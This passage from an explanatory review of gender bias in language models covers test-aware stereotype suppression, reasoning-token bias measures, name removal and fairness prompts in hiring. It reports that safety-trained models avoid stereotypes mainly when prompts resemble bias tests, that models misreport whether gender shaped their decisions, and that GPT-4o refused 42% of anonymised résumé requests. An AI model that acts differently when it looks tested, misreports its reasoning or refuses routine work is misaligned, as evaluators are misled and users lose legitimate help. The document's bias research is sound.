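| GPT-4 | 0.312 | 0.043 |
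| GPT-4o | 0.250 | 0.027 |

GPT-3.5 attributed the sentence about loving football to a girl every time, and the one about loving ballet nine times out of ten. Even when the child wrote about drawing themselves as a boy, nine of ten answers described a girl, and five of those nine gave diversity as a reason.

Fulgu and Capraro think this asymmetry comes from fine-tuning that encourages models to include women in traditionally male roles, without a similar effort to include men in traditionally female ones. That would also help explain why the models Menz and colleagues tested wrote about many women surgeons but almost no male nurses. But Fulgu and Capraro did not test versions of the models without this training, or include neutral sentences to show how often the models would choose a girl anyway. GPT-3.5 chose a girl as the writer 74% of the time overall, and a general preference for girls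 would produce the same asymmetry. The model's own explanation is also weak evidence, since Liu and colleagues found that models often misreport whether gender affected their decisions.

### When a task looks like a test

Alignment training may also teach models to avoid stereotypes mainly in questions that resemble bias tests. *Redirected, Not Removed* (2026) reports that safety-trained models suppressed stereotypes when a prompt was structured like one of these tests, but still relied on them in other tasks. Claude Haiku 4.5 strongly favoured answers that went against stereotypes in a question-answering task, with a stereotype score of 0.156. Both versions of Grok 4.1 tested had average scores above 0.82 and rarely refused to answer.

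The paper attributes the difference to safety training, and suggests that models without it are biased in every kind of task. That's plausible, but Claude and Grok come from different companies and differ in much more than safety training. Comparing the same model before and after this training would give stronger evidence.

Wording had a similar effect on GPT-4 in Fulgu and Capraro's experiments. GPT-4 rated abusing a man to prevent a nuclear apocalypse as more acceptable than abusing a woman, as did most of the newer models that Bolzoni and Capraro tested. This difference did not appear when GPT-4 ranked moral violations directly, so a developer who asked only for the ranking would have missed it.

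### Measuring effort instead of answers

If a model has learned to give even-handed answers, researchers need another way to detect its associations. *Implicit Bias-Like Patterns in Reasoning Models* (Lee and Lai, 2025) counted reasoning tokens, the pieces of text that some models generate while working towards a final answer. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the study in November 2026, but the five models it tested date from 2025.

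Lee and Lai adapted the Implicit Association Test by measuring the number of tokens a model uses to reach an answer instead of people's reaction time. In one prompt, they told the model to sort men with career and women with family, then gave it a name such as "Steve". In a separate prompt, they reversed the instruction. The correct answer for "Steve" was "career" in the first prompt and "family" in the second, so the task didn't require an opinion about Steve or about men. In the paper's illustration, the model uses 64 tokens to reach "career" and 192 to reach "family".

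Lee and Lai ran ten such tests, three of them about gender. The gender tests paired women and men with career or family, mathematics or the arts, and science or the arts. In all three, o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen-3 8B used more tokens when the instruction went against the stereotype. Across the whole study, o3-mini used 53% more tokens on average for unfamiliar pairings than for familiar ones, and DeepSeek-R1 showed smaller differences.

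Claude 3.7 Sonnet did the reverse on the gender tests, using about 48 to 67 more tokens when the instruction followed the stereotype. It also used more tokens for stereotyped pairings in the race tests, but it matched the other models' pattern for flowers, insects, musical instruments and weapons. Its reasoning included discussion of bias in 88% of cases, compared with less than 4% for the other models whose reasoning Lee and Lai could read. The abbreviation "IAT", for Implicit Association Test, also appeared in its reasoning 1,672 times.

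Lee and Lai think Claude's safety training probably caused this reversal, but they did not test a version without that training. Talk of bias doesn't fully explain the result, because Claude mentioned the test more often when the instruction went against the stereotype, yet wrote less overall in that condition.

The experiment shows that an association can affect how a model reaches an answer even when it doesn't change the answer, but not that the model is secretly prejudiced. The four other models also needed more tokens to pair flowers with unpleasant words, so the measure may partly reflect how unusual an instruction is. Lee and Lai also did not test whether models that use more tokens for "women and career" rate women lower, so a model might write a longer explanation and still treat a woman's job application fairly.

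Reasoning might also help a model avoid stereotypes. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* found that it reduces implicit bias only in some cases. In Rozado's comparison of CVs, models that reasoned for longer were no less biased.

### Removing names and gender fields

The most reliable way to stop a model from using someone's gender is to remove the information that reveals it. The table compares this with instructions that researchers have tried in hiring and selection tasks.

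| Change | Study | Gap before | Gap after | Side effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove names | Hoffstedde and colleagues | women scored 0.139 points higher | 0.004 points | GPT-4o refused 42% of requests |
| Remove the gender field but keep names | Rozado | women chosen 56.4% of the time | 54.1% | none reported |
| Tell the model to ignore name and gender | Hoffstedde and colleagues | women scored 0.162 points higher | 0.137 points | the gap grew in Llama 3.3 70B |
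| Ask for reasons | Gerszberg and colleagues | varied by model | no consistent improvement | 15% to 40% fewer hires |
| Add a statement about diversity and fairness | Gerszberg and colleagues | varied by model | no consistent improvement | large gaps remained in some models |

Hoffstedde and colleagues used a program that replaced every name with the same label. The women's and men's versions of each résumé differed only in the name, so this made them identical and was bound to remove any gender effect from the scores. The models still gave the identical versions different scores about 17% of the time because of noise.

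GPT-4o's refusals could be a serious problem for an employer, because removing names could introduce a new kind of unfairness if the model refuses some applications more often than others. Hoffstedde and colleagues left GPT-4o out of the results for removing names, which is probably why the gap before names were removed is smaller than in the row about ignoring gender.

Removing only the gender field had a much smaller effect in Rozado's experiment, because the names still revealed most people's gender. Women's lead over an even split fell by about a third, from 6.4 to 4.1 percentage points.

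Real CVs can reveal gender through other details, such as hobbies, membership of a women's network or a gap for maternity leave. Wording can also matter, as it did in the salary experiment by Keita and colleagues. Rozado therefore recommends checking the results for women and men after removing the obvious clues. An employer would have to store applicants' gender separately to do this.

This remedy also suits some tasks better than others. A hospital can hide a surgeon's name while comparing applicants, but a match report has to name the player. For a letter of recommendation, someone could ask a model for a draft about "the applicant" and add the name and pronouns later. None of these experiments tested that approach.

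### Telling the model to be fair

Instructions are easier to add than a program that removes names, but they are much less reliable. In the Japanese study, Hoffstedde and colleagues instructed models to disregard the applicant's name and gender and judge only skills, experience and achievements. The gap fell overall, but not by a statistically significant amount. It shrank in GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, but grew in Llama 3.3 70B, where it became statistically significant. The study tested only one wording, so another might work better.

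Gerszberg and colleagues also tried asking older models to explain their answers and telling them to uphold the company's values of diversity, equity and inclusion. Neither approach consistently reduced bias. Asking for explanations also made the models hire 15% to 26% fewer people overall with the ordinary prompt, and 34% to 40% fewer with the diversity statement. Even if this had closed the gap between women and men, it would have changed the outcome for many applicants of both genders.

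Some of the largest gaps in that study occurred with prompts meant to reduce bias. With one such prompt, Llama 2 13B was up to three times as likely to hire women as men. Mistral's 11-cent pay gap for consultants also came from a prompt that included the diversity statement.

Some improvements may not have shown up in the study's overall measure of success, though, because it defined bias as 1 minus the *p*-value. With thousands of answers, even a small gap can have a *p*-value close to zero, so the measure might barely change if an instruction halved the gap.

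In writing tasks, too, a fairness instruction can help one model and make another worse. Wan and Chang told three models to avoid gender and racial bias in how agentic their language was. They measured bias as the variance between groups. With only two groups, we can convert this back into the approximate size of the gap:

gap = √(2 × variance)

The table shows the gaps between women and men before and after the instruction, on the same agentic-minus-communal scale as Wan and Chang's other results.

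| Type of text | GPT-3.5 | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 8.7 → 7.7 | 11.0 → 6.2 | 8.6 → 8.3 |
| Reviews of professors | 6.7 → 5.6 | 8.6 → 15.7 | 11.7 → 4.6 |
| Reference letters | 9.3 → 2.5 | 10.9 → 11.8 | 9.5 → 6.9 |

With the instruction, the gap between women and men shrank in seven of the nine cases. Both exceptions came from Mistral, whose gap in reviews nearly doubled. Wan and Chang emphasise that the instruction often made bias worse, which is true of their results for race and gender combined.

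Variance measures only how far apart the groups are, so a gap can shrink and still change direction. GPT-3.5's reviews of White professors favoured men by 5.6 points before the instruction and women by 16.8 points after it. The instruction also increased GPT-3.5's gap in biographies of Black people from 3.4 to 18.7 points in men's favour. These examples are not typical, because Wan and Chang selected them to illustrate what can go wrong. But they show why a developer should check each group separately and look at the direction of the gap as well as its size.

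### Rewriting the text afterwards

In the published version of their study, Wan and Chang propose correcting the text after the model has written it. A classifier finds sentences with communal language, and a model rewrites only those. They report that this was more effective and reliable than instructing the model.

Rewriting has an advantage over an instruction because the classifier selects the sentences to change, so the result depends less on how the model interprets "fair". But if researchers use the same classifier to select the sentences and score the result, the score will partly measure how well the rewriting meets that classifier's criteria. Human readers might still notice a difference between the women's and men's letters.

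The survey *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models* (2023) warns that rewriting can itself introduce bias, and that deciding what to rewrite is a value judgement. Communal language isn't necessarily a mistake. If a surgeon is unusually kind to frightened patients, a letter that leaves this out is less accurate. Changing "she supported the team" to "she led the team" makes the letter more agentic, but the new sentence is false if somebody else was in charge.
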